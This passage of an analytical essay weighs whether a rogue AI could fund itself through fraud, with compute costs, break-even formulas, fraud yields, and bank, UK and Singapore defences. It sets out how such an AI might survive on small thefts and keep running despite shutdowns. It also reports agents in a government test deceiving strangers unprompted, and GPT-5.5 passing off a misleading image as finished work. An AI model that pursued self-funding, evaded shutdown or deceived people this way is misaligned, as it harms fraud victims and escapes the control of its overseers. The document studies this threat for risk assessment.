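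However, people ran every one of the profitable operations, and much of their work was reading, writing and programming. A defender of the inference can argue that language models may now take over this work. WannaCry demanded the same $300 from a hospital as from a student, because it had no way to distinguish them. A language model could read the files on an infected machine, work out who owned it and negotiate with thousands of victims at once. The median ransom in 2025 was $59,565. If only 100 of WannaCry's 200,000 machines had led to a payment of that size, the operators would have collected about $6 million, more than 40 times what they got. This estimate is probably too high, since companies pay such sums when attackers have disabled much of their network, and infecting one office computer gives far less leverage.

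There are early signs of the change. Arete (2026), a company that helps ransomware victims, observed that gangs appeared to be increasingly using AI to search stolen data for the most damaging material. METR found that the attackers who probed its systems in May 2026 relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. In both cases, people were apparently still running the attacks.

Better language skills would help less with the other human jobs. Repairing a botnet after a takedown takes programming, but also new servers and sometimes help from other criminals. Cash-out has become harder even for experienced gangs that have already chosen their victims and negotiated a ransom. Chainalysis found that ransomware operators left more of their money untouched in 2024 than ever before, probably because they feared that police would trace it once they moved it.

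The argument that language models will take over the tasks that still needed people is therefore convincing for targeting and negotiation, and plausible for repairs. It is weak for cash-out, unless the AI steals computing power directly or finds suppliers who accept its cryptocurrency. Emotet, Smominru and LockBit all needed people to rebuild and keep earning, so a botnet that did both after police had arrested everyone who ran it would be much stronger evidence that an AI could acquire resources on its own than another large deepfake theft.

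## What a self-funding AI would cost and what fraud would pay

An AI that does not steal its computing power has to pay for it, and that cost determines how much it would need to take from victims. Qu and colleagues put this as a break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud services + transactions + retries

Both sides cover the same period, such as a day or a week. Inference is the cost of running the model, whether the agent pays by the token or rents processors. Tools are outside services that charge for use. Cloud services are the servers and storage that hold the agent's own program and files. Transactions are the fees for sending cryptocurrency. Retries are the money wasted on failed steps. If one attempt in five fails and the agent has to repeat it, the steps cost 25 percent more.

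Qu and colleagues use the condition to separate the first two of four levels of independence. At Level 1, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor pays its costs. At Level 2, it controls its own money and breaks even, though a hosting company can still stop it by closing one account. At Level 3, it starts new copies of itself faster than anyone shuts them down. At Level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code when conditions change. Income from fraud could bring an agent to Level 2, but it would help the agent reach Level 3 only if the agent could also keep opening new accounts.

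### What the condition leaves out for a thief

The condition leaves out frozen funds and laundering fees. A freeze can also cover money saved from earlier frauds, so the loss may be larger than the latest payment.

Fraudsters also lose money when banks block their accounts. The FBI describes a March 2025 fraud in which a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, which the bank then froze. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sender's bank, which recalled the payment, so the second fraud earned nothing even though it had deceived its victim.

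Income from fraud is also irregular. Qu and colleagues say an agent would need reserves to cover periods of low income, but the formula does not include the size of those reserves.

### Three running costs

The cheapest arrangement is a single agent that pays for access to a company's model. Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax's claim that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Running an agent continuously at that price would cost about $24 a day, or $8,760 a year. Qu and colleagues also name two services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, so an agent could pay without a bank account.

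A more capable model costs more. Suppose an agent takes a step every 30 seconds, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 300 each time. At the prices assumed earlier for a small commercial model ($1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written), it would spend about $62 a day. With a model five times as expensive, it would spend about $310. A discount for text the model has just read could lower both figures considerably.

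An AI that ran an openly available model on a rented server would not need a model company's permission. Such servers usually have eight GPUs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists a median price of $3.92 an hour in November 2026 for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rented without a long-term commitment. At that price, eight cost about $753 a day, or $275,000 a year.

The price depends heavily on the supplier. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives list prices from $1.99 to $12.29 per H100-hour, so eight GPUs could cost from $140,000 to $861,000 a year. A large model may also not fit on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, because its weights can take up a terabyte. Before an update due in October 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a server with eight B300s, newer GPUs with more memory, at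 $112.32 an hour, or about $984,000 a year.

At the median price, a server that runs 32 agents at once costs less than paying a dollar an hour for each agent. If each handled 32 agents, a thousand servers could run 32,000, but the AI would have to find 8,000 GPUs. On 5 November, Sarı could confirm that H100s were available in only 30 percent of listings.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Cost per year |
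|---|---|---|
| One agent, model at $1 an hour | $24 | $8,760 |
| One agent, small commercial model at assumed prices | $62 | $22,600 |
| One agent, model five times as expensive | $310 | $113,000 |
| One server with eight H100s | $753 | $275,000 |
| A thousand such servers | $753,000 | $275 million |

The table leaves out tools, retries and transaction fees. These could easily add a quarter to the cost of a single agent, but they would not change its order of magnitude.

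Even a thousand servers would be very little compared with what the largest companies are building. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Renting a thousand servers for a year would cost less than 0.04 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because capital spending buys buildings and equipment that last for years, and not all of it is for AI.

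The $25.6 million stolen from Arup would rent about 1,170 GPUs for a year at an illustrative $2.50 per GPU-hour. It would rent about 745, enough for 93 servers, at the November 2026 median of $3.92, and about 490 at the $5.97 that IntuitionLabs found for a prepaid reservation with AWS in October. All three estimates assume that the thief could spend the whole amount.

### What a successful fraud brings in

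The FBI recorded 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.047 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. It also recorded 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,100 per complaint. One successful business email compromise with the average loss would pay to run the dollar-an-hour agent continuously for 14 years.

A fraudster would average less than $123,000 per attempt, because that figure comes from complaints and few failed attempts lead to one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the average return per attempt is $123.

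Very large losses also raise the average. A single loss the size of Arup's would add about $1,000 to the average across all 24,768 complaints, so an agent that commits only a few thefts should probably expect much less than $123,000 from each. Complaints that report no loss lower the average, but the FBI does not say how many there are.

### From gross to net yield

A simple formula gives the net yield of an attempt:

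net yield = success rate × average payment × share not recovered × share left after laundering − cost of the attempt

The average payment in business email compromise is $123,000. Suppose the agent spends five hours on each attempt, at a dollar an hour, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Suppose also that banks recover 30 percent of the money and laundering costs 20 percent of the rest. The agent then keeps 56 percent of what victims pay (0.7 × 0.8), so the average attempt brings in about $69 and nets about $64 after the $5 cost.

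The success rate is a guess, but there is some evidence on recoveries. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen payments. In 2025 it took up only 3,900 cases, and it froze $679 million of the $1.164 billion at stake in them, or 58 percent. These cases averaged almost $300,000, and because speed matters so much, they probably had better prospects than most. Even if all the frozen money had come from business email compromise, it would equal only 22 percent of the reported losses to that fraud. The example uses a recovery rate of 30 percent because banks also recall some payments without the FBI's help. The 20 percent laundering fee is also an assumption, taken from the top of the 10 to 20 percent range of discounts at which some vendors sell stolen cryptocurrency.

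The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Worse for the agent | Net yield per attempt | Better for the agent | Net yield per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 in 10,000 | $2 | 1 in 100 | $684 |
| Share recovered | 58% | $36 | 10% | $84 |
| Laundering fee | 50% | $38 | 10% | $72 |
| Cost of the attempt | $50 | $19 | $1 | $68 |

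The success rate affects the result most, because it could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. The average payment affects the result in the same way, so an agent whose victims paid $12,300 each would also net only about $2 per attempt. With the other assumptions unchanged, the agent breaks even at one success in about 13,800 attempts. This low break-even rate explains why fraud can look so promising as a source of income for an AI.

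However, the ranges for recovery and laundering describe established gangs. For an AI acting alone, the share it can keep may be the most important term in the formula, because without a safe account it could keep nothing.

The agent in this example would also need enough money at the start to keep going until an attempt succeeds. At five hours per attempt, it makes 4.8 attempts a day and waits an average of about 208 days for a success, with a 17 percent chance of going a full year without one. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one success before its money runs out, it would need about $11,500, or about $115,000 if the success rate were one in 10,000.

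Qu and colleagues accept that agents will find it too hard to support themselves in the near term, but argue that an agent doesn't have to make a profit all the time or in every kind of work. It could specialise in one profitable task, or run only now and then. Pausing would make a small reserve last longer, since storing an agent's files costs far less than running a model. But it would not reduce the number of attempts needed for a success, and the agent would need a reliable way to start again. Qu and colleagues also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend, so there is little evidence on whether real agents would make a profit.

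### Staying in operation

Three thresholds matter for the argument about rogue AI: staying in operation, growing, and rivalling a major developer. They measure how large an AI's operation becomes, unlike Qu and colleagues' levels, which measure how independent the AI is. An independent AI could still have a very small operation.

If an AI kept 56 percent of what its victims paid, it would make about $69,000 from an average business email compromise and about $22,500 from an average romance fraud. The table shows how many successes a year would cover each running cost. The running costs already include unsuccessful attempts, because the agents make those attempts during the hours the costs cover.

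| Arrangement | Business email compromises needed per year | Romance frauds needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at $1 an hour | One every eight years | One every two and a half years |
| One server with eight H100s | 4 | 12 |
| A thousand such servers | About 4,000 | About 12,200 |

Fraud on the observed scale could easily pay to run one agent or one server. Four successful thefts a year at the average payment would cover a server, and that would be a poor result for an organised gang. Even if the typical payment were a tenth of the average, about 40 thefts a year would be enough. The cost of computing is therefore a weak reason to doubt that a rogue AI could survive on fraud. Its need for starting capital, accounts that can receive money and suppliers willing to accept that money is a much better reason.

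Shutdowns would raise the cost, though perhaps not by much. Suppose an AI rents its server a week at a time, paying in advance, and the host closes its account once a month on average, halfway through the week. If the AI gets no refund, it loses about $2,600 each time, which adds 12 percent to its costs. Finding a new host, moving a large model and losing touch with victims in the meantime could cost it more.

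### Growing

Additional copies of an agent may compete for the same victims, so the number of thefts needed is a better guide to growth than the profit from the first theft.

Paying for a thousand servers would take about 4,000 business email compromises of average size a year, or about 19 thefts as large as the one from Arup. Four thousand is 16 percent of the number of compromises reported to the FBI in 2025. The group in the US indictment described earlier allegedly stole $129 million in about 20 months, or roughly $77 million a year. At the assumed rates of loss, that would pay for about 160 servers.

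An AI as successful as that group could therefore grow from one server to more than a hundred. That would be a serious problem, since each server might run dozens of agents. But an AI might keep less of the money than experienced launderers do. To grow much larger, it would have to take a substantial share of all fraud proceeds or find another source of income.

The "Rogue Replication Timeline" version of *AI 2027* describes much faster growth. In this fictional scenario, about 100,000 rogue AIs exist by November 2026, and 70 percent of them aim to generate income. At a dollar an hour each, all 100,000 would cost $876 million a year to run. Covering that by fraud alone would take about 12,700 average business email compromises, roughly half as many as people reported to the FBI in 2025. The scenario does not require fraud to pay for everything, but frauds that could easily support one agent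 would quickly become insufficient as the population grew.

### Rivalling a major developer

Fraud could not pay for an AI to compete with the largest developers. If one AI had stolen every dollar in the FBI's 2025 total of $20.9 billion and kept 56 percent, it would have had about $11.7 billion, or 1.6 percent of the capital spending that the four companies planned for 2026. The FBI's total leaves out unreported fraud and most fraud outside the United States, but even ten times as much money would be only about 16 percent of that spending.

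Defenders of the inference can reply that a rogue AI would not need to match this spending. Developers need enormous computing power to train new models and serve many millions of customers, whereas an AI that already had its weights would only have to run them. This is a good reason to think an AI could be dangerous without meeting the third threshold. But the cost of training makes fraud a poor explanation of how an AI could build successors as capable as the leading companies' models, unless it also stole those models.

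### Cheaper computing and more competition

GPU rental prices have recently risen, although arguments about self-funding AI often assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent as demand for AI models soared. In a worked example for March 2025, AWS used a price of $31.46 an hour for a reserved server with eight H100s. By October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the price was $47.76, or 52 percent more. For a server with H200s, a later model, ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported an increase from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, and AWS later listed the server at $47.76.

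Qu and colleagues nevertheless describe the cost of running models as falling rapidly. This cost can fall while GPU prices rise, because developers can make smaller models that do the same work in less processor time. If a task needs two thirds less processor time and the hourly price rises by half, the task costs half as much. An agent has to cover the cost of its tasks, so a rise in GPU prices does not by itself make self-funding harder.

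Cheaper inference would still add little to the profits of a fraud that already works. In the example of business email compromise, the $5 running cost is only about 7 percent of the money the agent keeps, and halving it would raise the net yield from $64 to about $66. The saving would matter more for frauds that succeed too rarely to be worth attempting now. Some would become profitable, because the agent could break even with one success in about 27,600 attempts instead of 13,800.

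Human criminals and other AIs could make the same saving. If their extra attempts made victims more careful and cut the success rate to one in 3,000, the net yield would fall to about $20 even with the cheaper model. Herley and Florêncio's economic model predicts such a fall for any fraud that is easy to copy.

The FBI's figures give that prediction mixed support. Complaints of business email compromise rose by 15 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint fell by 10 percent, from about $137,100 to $123,000. Complaints of confidence and romance fraud rose by 30 percent over the same period, but the average loss also rose, from about $36,600 to $40,100. Complaints are an imperfect measure of competition because they don't show how many fraudsters there are or how many attempts they make.

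Falling costs would therefore help an AI agent most with staying in operation, because even a barely profitable fraud could cover its expenses. They would help it less with growing, because more competitors would be looking for the same victims. They would do almost nothing to help it catch up with major developers, who could use the same savings to run larger models or more copies of them.

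## How banks, platforms and governments respond to impersonation fraud

The estimates of how much fraud would earn assumed that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and that the thief keeps 56 percent of what victims send. Companies, banks and governments can lower both figures by stopping a payment before it leaves, closing the account that receives it, or recovering the money afterwards.

### Before the payment

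The simplest defence is to confirm a request through a channel the employee already knows. An employee who gets an urgent message that appears to come from the chief executive can ring the number in the company directory. This works however good the imitation is, because the real executive answers. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, but only after making 15 transfers.

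Dual approval requires a second person to authorise a large payment. That person was not on the fake call and has not spent a week receiving secret messages from the supposed executive. The defence is weaker if the second person trusts the first without checking.

In the UK, banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. This can catch a payment meant for a supplier that is about to go to a stranger. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banking trade body UK Finance, explains that such checks do less against investment scams. The victim intends to pay that account and trusts the person behind it, so an on-screen warning often doesn't stop the payment.

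Banks can also delay an unusual transfer, which gives the customer time to ring someone and the bank time to ask questions. Branch staff who suspect fraud can call the police under the Banking Protocol scheme. They made 12,034 such calls in 2025, and UK Finance credits the scheme with saving customers £58.8 million that year.

Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they believe is about to send money to a scammer, even if that person insists on paying. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order suspends transfers, cash machine access and credit, but leaves the person money for living expenses. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it five times. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework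 for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*.

The police treat restriction orders as a last resort. They had issued 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026).

### At the receiving account

Identity checks tie an account to a real person, so investigators can look for that person and a bank can refuse to serve them again. After the account is open, the bank tries to detect money mules by looking for signs that a customer is passing on stolen money. According to UK Finance, its members disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025.

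BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, writes in a foreword to the same report that mule activity reported by nine UK institutions rose by 16 percent. The increase could mean more mules or better detection. BioCatch also warns that criminals use deepfakes when they open accounts.

Singapore also restricts people who lend out their accounts. Under its Facility Restriction Framework, people linked to mule offences may lose access to banking services and mobile lines, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 231 scammers and money mules in islandwide enforcement operation* (2026). The restrictions can apply to suspects who are still under investigation if the police consider them a risk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill introduced* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in August 2026, that would strengthen the framework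 and make it easier for police and companies to share information.

### After the payment

A victim who notices quickly can ask the bank to recall the money. In the US, the FBI's recovery team can send the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and ask it to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to a second bank, the team can pursue it there. The table shows the team's results. The 2023 figures come from the FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2023* (2024) and the 2024 figures from TRM Labs' *A Record-Breaking Year for Cybercrime*, which gives the amount frozen and the rate but not the amount at stake.

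| Year | Amount at stake in the team's cases | Amount frozen | Share frozen | Amount frozen as a share of all losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% | 4.3% |
| 2024 | About $850 million | $561 million | 66% | 3.4% |
| 2025 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | 3.3% |

The team freezes more money each year but a smaller share of what it pursues. That share may have fallen partly because the team's cases have changed. The FBI (2026) reports that more of them now involve tech-support fraud and account takeovers, and that a single takeover can include 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. The last column is more relevant to a thief's income because most losses never reach the team.

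Companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to match the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze coins at a particular address. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million during a US investigation of romance-baiting scams. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin have no issuer that could do this, but an exchange can freeze coins that customers deposit with it.

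Governments can also seize the proceeds. The Scam Center Strike Force, a group of US agencies that targets scam compounds in Southeast Asia, had frozen or seized more than $580 million in cryptocurrency by February 2026, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026). That is about 4 percent of what Chainalysis traced to cryptocurrency scams in 2025 alone.

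### Operation Level Up

The FBI and the US Secret Service began Operation Level Up in January 2024 to warn people who were still sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. Investigators use victims' reports and the public blockchain to find others who are paying the same fraudsters, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of ‘pig butchering’ crypto scams* (2025). Agents then call or email those people.

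The FBI says the operation had notified more than 8,000 victims by the end of 2025 and saved them more than $500 million. By April 2026 the totals were almost 9,000 victims and $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). Of the 3,780 people agents notified in 2025, 78 percent had not known they were being scammed. Agents stopped one of them from selling her house to invest $500,000.

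The savings are harder to verify than the notifications, because they depend on how much victims would have sent without the call. Estimated savings for 2025 are $225.9 million, or about $60,000 per person. Some victims would have run out of money or become suspicious anyway, and others might have lost much more. Even if correct, the estimate equals less than 3 percent of the investment fraud losses reported to the FBI that year. The operation probably helps the few victims it reaches a great deal.

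### Who has to act, and who pays

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. The rule excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and banks can refuse to refund customers who took too little care. It does not cover larger companies, so it would not have helped a firm like Arup.

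The refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, not to the thief, so it can affect crime only through what the banks do to avoid paying. The half share paid by receiving banks matters most here, because those banks previously had little financial reason to look for money mules among their customers.

The PSR (2026), the UK's payments regulator, says that victims got back 88 percent of the money lost in the first 18 months, or £316 million, excluding claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counted nearly all reported losses and found that the refunded share had risen from 54 to 65 percent.

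Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, is aimed first at banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. Once the government designates a sector, its firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and can be fined around A$50 million if they don't. Victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties.

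Banks in the euro area have had to offer to check the payee's name since October 2025. The following month, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a wider Payment Services Regulation, with a transition period before it applies. Under that agreement, banks would refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. A platform that ignored a report of fraudulent content might have to compensate the bank.

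US rules are more scattered. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so automated calls that use one generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling gives regulators another way to pursue callers, but people committing fraud have little reason to ask for consent. Nacha, which sets the rules for a large US bank-transfer network, announced changes for 2026 meant to prevent business email compromise and improve the recovery of stolen money (Nacha, 2025).

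The US has put more effort into pursuing the scam networks themselves. In March 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made fraud by foreign-backed criminal networks a priority. The following month, police in Dubai and Thailand, working with the FBI and Chinese authorities, arrested at least 276 people and dismantled at least nine scam centres.

### What happened to fraud in the UK

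Britain has the most detailed evidence on whether such rules reduce fraud. Frontier Economics found that the value of scam payments made through Faster Payments, the main system for UK bank transfers, was about 21 percent lower in the year after reimbursement began than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The amount going to scams fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent through the system.

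The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no untouched group for comparison. Its best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23 percent at most. We would expect this gap if the prospect of paying refunds drove the change, but some of it would have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next. Frontier concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall, while the PSR attributes all of it to the policy in its own summary.

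UK Finance's totals appear to contradict this, with losses to authorised push payment fraud rising by 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million. But UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, while Frontier dates it by the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the cases in the 2025 total began before the rule took effect. Frontier's estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it provides little information about romance-baiting and other slow frauds.

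UK Finance's figures also show a large change in the kinds of fraud that succeed.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a chief executive | £12.7 million | £11.6 million | £5.6 million |
| Impersonating police or bank staff | £137.3 million | £78.9 million | £55.5 million |
| Other impersonation | £77.5 million | £57.3 million | £36.9 million |
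| False invoices and changed bank details | £56.7 million | £50.3 million | £41.3 million |
| Romance | £30.9 million | £36.5 million | £39.2 million |
| Advance fees | £32.1 million | £31.3 million | £58.4 million |
| Goods that never arrive | £64.1 million | £85.9 million | £118.1 million |
| Investment | £171.7 million | £107.8 million | £221.5 million |

Even as voice clones and deepfakes became cheap, losses fell in the first four types, where the victim thinks the money is going to someone they already trust, such as their bank or employer. Reimbursement cannot explain the whole fall, since losses to police and bank impersonation had already dropped by 43 percent between 2021 and 2023. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings during payment.

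In the other four types, the fraudster persuades the victim to trust someone new. Losses to all four reached a record in 2025. Two of them, romance and investment fraud, often depend on long conversation, which language models do well. British defences have therefore worked better against frauds like the one at Arup than against the kind that might be easiest for an AI to run.

### Whether the losses moved elsewhere

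Some fraud probably moved to payments that the UK rule does not cover. Frontier estimates that individuals' losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase would offset about half of the £73 million fall. The two figures use different dating methods, so half is only a rough upper limit on the offset from payments abroad.

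Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are harder to interpret. Scam losses through them rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but had been growing since early 2023, well before the rule. Most of these losses are already in the data behind Frontier's main estimate, so subtracting them would count them twice. The consumer group Which? says scams also increased sharply in transfers between accounts at the same bank, another type of payment outside the scheme.

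Singapore's figures suggest that scam losses can fall across a whole country. Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports that losses fell from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. The number of scam cases had already dropped from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, the first fall in eight years, according to Asia News Network's *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers*.

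The 12 orders restricting victims' accounts can directly explain little of the fall of more than 10,000 cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits a range of measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta on impersonation scams and restrictions on suspected mules. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The police also count only cases that people in Singapore report, so the count would fall if gangs switched to victims in other countries.

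A government that drives fraud abroad protects its own citizens, but this matters little to the argument about rogue AI, because an AI could take money from victims in any country. Its potential income would fall only if fraud brought in less money worldwide, and there is little sign of that. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent in 2025, and Chainalysis's global figures for cryptocurrency scams have not fallen either.

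### Whether defences would stop a rogue AI

The sixth premise of the argument from fraud is that defences would not stop an AI from making money this way. A sceptic can reply that payment controls work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. A bank delays a transfer because the amount or the payee is unusual, and a finance department rings the real chief executive to check a request. Operation Level Up would also work against an AI, because an AI that collected cryptocurrency from many victims would leave the same trail on the blockchain as a gang.

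An AI would also be more vulnerable than a gang when receiving the money, because without a legal identity it would depend on accounts in other people's names, which banks can close. Singapore's restrictions on mules leave fewer people with accounts to lend, which would make it harder for an AI to receive stolen money, the stage of fraud where it has the fewest alternatives.

The sceptic can add that defences tighten after losses. UK losses to chief-executive impersonation fell by 53 percent in 2025. But the total came from only 197 cases, and one theft the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled it.

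Governments tighten fraud rules slowly, while an AI agent could try a new method the same day an old one failed. Ten months passed between the final version of the UK's reimbursement rule and the day it took effect. Singapore took about as long to get from public consultation to the first day it could issue a restriction order. Before that, it took years of losses to persuade both governments to act.

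Coverage is also uneven. Before the UK rule, the payment firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their size, as those with the lowest. A firm that halved its rate from 25 times the lowest would still be at about 12 times. These gaps are within one well-regulated country, and gaps between countries are probably larger.

An AI that needed only enough money to keep running could get it by exploiting these weak points on a small scale. The average British victim of a scam involving undelivered goods loses £671, and about ten such payments would run the dollar-an-hour agent for a year, before laundering costs. Thefts this small also attract little attention. The UK's scam losses fell partly because of a shift towards smaller payments, and the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value frauds.

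A fall of a fifth in the total value of scams, like the one in Britain, would not stop an AI from profiting either. In the earlier example of business email compromise, the agent could still break even if its success rate fell by more than nine tenths. Denying the thief a usable account could make such a fraud unprofitable at once, while defences that only lower the success rate would have to improve enormously to do the same.

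The defences of late 2026 are much more likely to stop a rogue AI from growing rich through fraud than to stop it from surviving on fraud. A large theft is more likely than a small one to be delayed, frozen or held for a second approval, and an AI would need many large thefts to pay for a thousand servers. To survive, it would need only a few small payments and one account that stayed open, and no country's controls reliably prevent that.

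### Whether today's frauds improve later defences

Each fraud may also make the next one harder. If so, AI-enabled fraud by people could leave banks better prepared for a rogue AI, which would make it weaker evidence of future danger than it appears.

Some defences developed because people stole money would probably also apply to an AI, including name checks, payment delays, mule detection and quick contact between banks. Other defences depend on the offender being human. The 276 people arrested in the raids on scam centres can go to prison, and their arrest may deter others. Police could not raid a compound to stop an AI running on rented servers, although they could still arrest anyone who lent it an account.

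Marketing-Interactive reports that Singapore's police, while announcing the fall in cases, warned that scammers continue to adapt by using messaging apps, online advertisements and newer platform features. A later AI could start with scammers' methods, since much of what they have learned is in public reports and court records. Defences developed against human fraudsters could also have gaps. If banks concentrate on large and sudden transfers because those have cost them most, they may be slow to notice thousands of small ones.

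Researchers could use existing data to test whether defenders are learning faster than criminals. They could measure how long each new method of fraud stays profitable after it is first publicly reported. If that time is getting shorter, defenders are catching up. They could also track what criminals pay to use a bank account or launder money. A rising price would suggest that usable accounts are becoming scarce. It would be better evidence than a fall in one country's losses, which could more easily be the result of fraud moving elsewhere.

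Australia and the EU are introducing their new rules at different times, so researchers will have another chance to test such rules by comparing losses before and after each change. If they date each fraud by when the payment was made and include payments abroad and in cryptocurrency, they would avoid the two problems that make the British results hard to interpret.

None of this would show directly that a bank's experience with human fraudsters helps it stop AI. A bank could test this by inviting researchers to run simulated frauds against its controls in a closed trial, using its own money and test accounts. Human testers would run some of the frauds and AI agents would run the rest. If the bank caught both equally often, its experience with human criminals would probably protect it against a rogue AI too. If it caught the agents much less often, its defenses against human fraud would not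 carry over well to AI.

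## What AI agents have done without a human operator

AI agents that researchers or owners let run without approving each action give more direct evidence of what an AI could do alone than frauds that people commit with AI. Some of these agents tried to earn money lawfully. During a British government test in July 2026, others tried to deceive strangers without being told to.

### Freelance work

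In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could do the kind of freelance work that many accounts of self-funding AI rely on. They collected 240 finished projects from professionals on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each agent got the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent's work met that standard on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

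By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5, from an early count of 218 projects. Part of the gain probably came from a better setup. The 2025 agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150, and a second agent criticised its work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

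These scores measure the quality of the work, not whether it would make a profit. The average project was worth $632.60, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and Fable 5 did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn about $100 per attempt. If an attempt cost the full $150 limit, it would lose about $50. Most attempts cost less than that, so it might make a small profit. But the median project was worth only $200, which would bring in about $32 per attempt. Any profit would therefore depend on a few expensive commissions.

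An agent could improve its income by taking only the jobs it does well. In the 2025 tests, the successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But the agent would have to judge whether its work was good enough, which current models do poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice as many as human evaluators accepted.

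In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A hurried client might have paid for the work, and the agent would then have earned money by deception without anyone planning a fraud.

The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's work. Scale AI says the index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, so no agent had to find work, agree a price or deal with a complaint. An account that disappointed five clients out of six would soon struggle to get new ones. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

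Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. That score includes credit for partly finished work, for which a client might pay nothing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including those two newer ones, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

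### A shop and a blog

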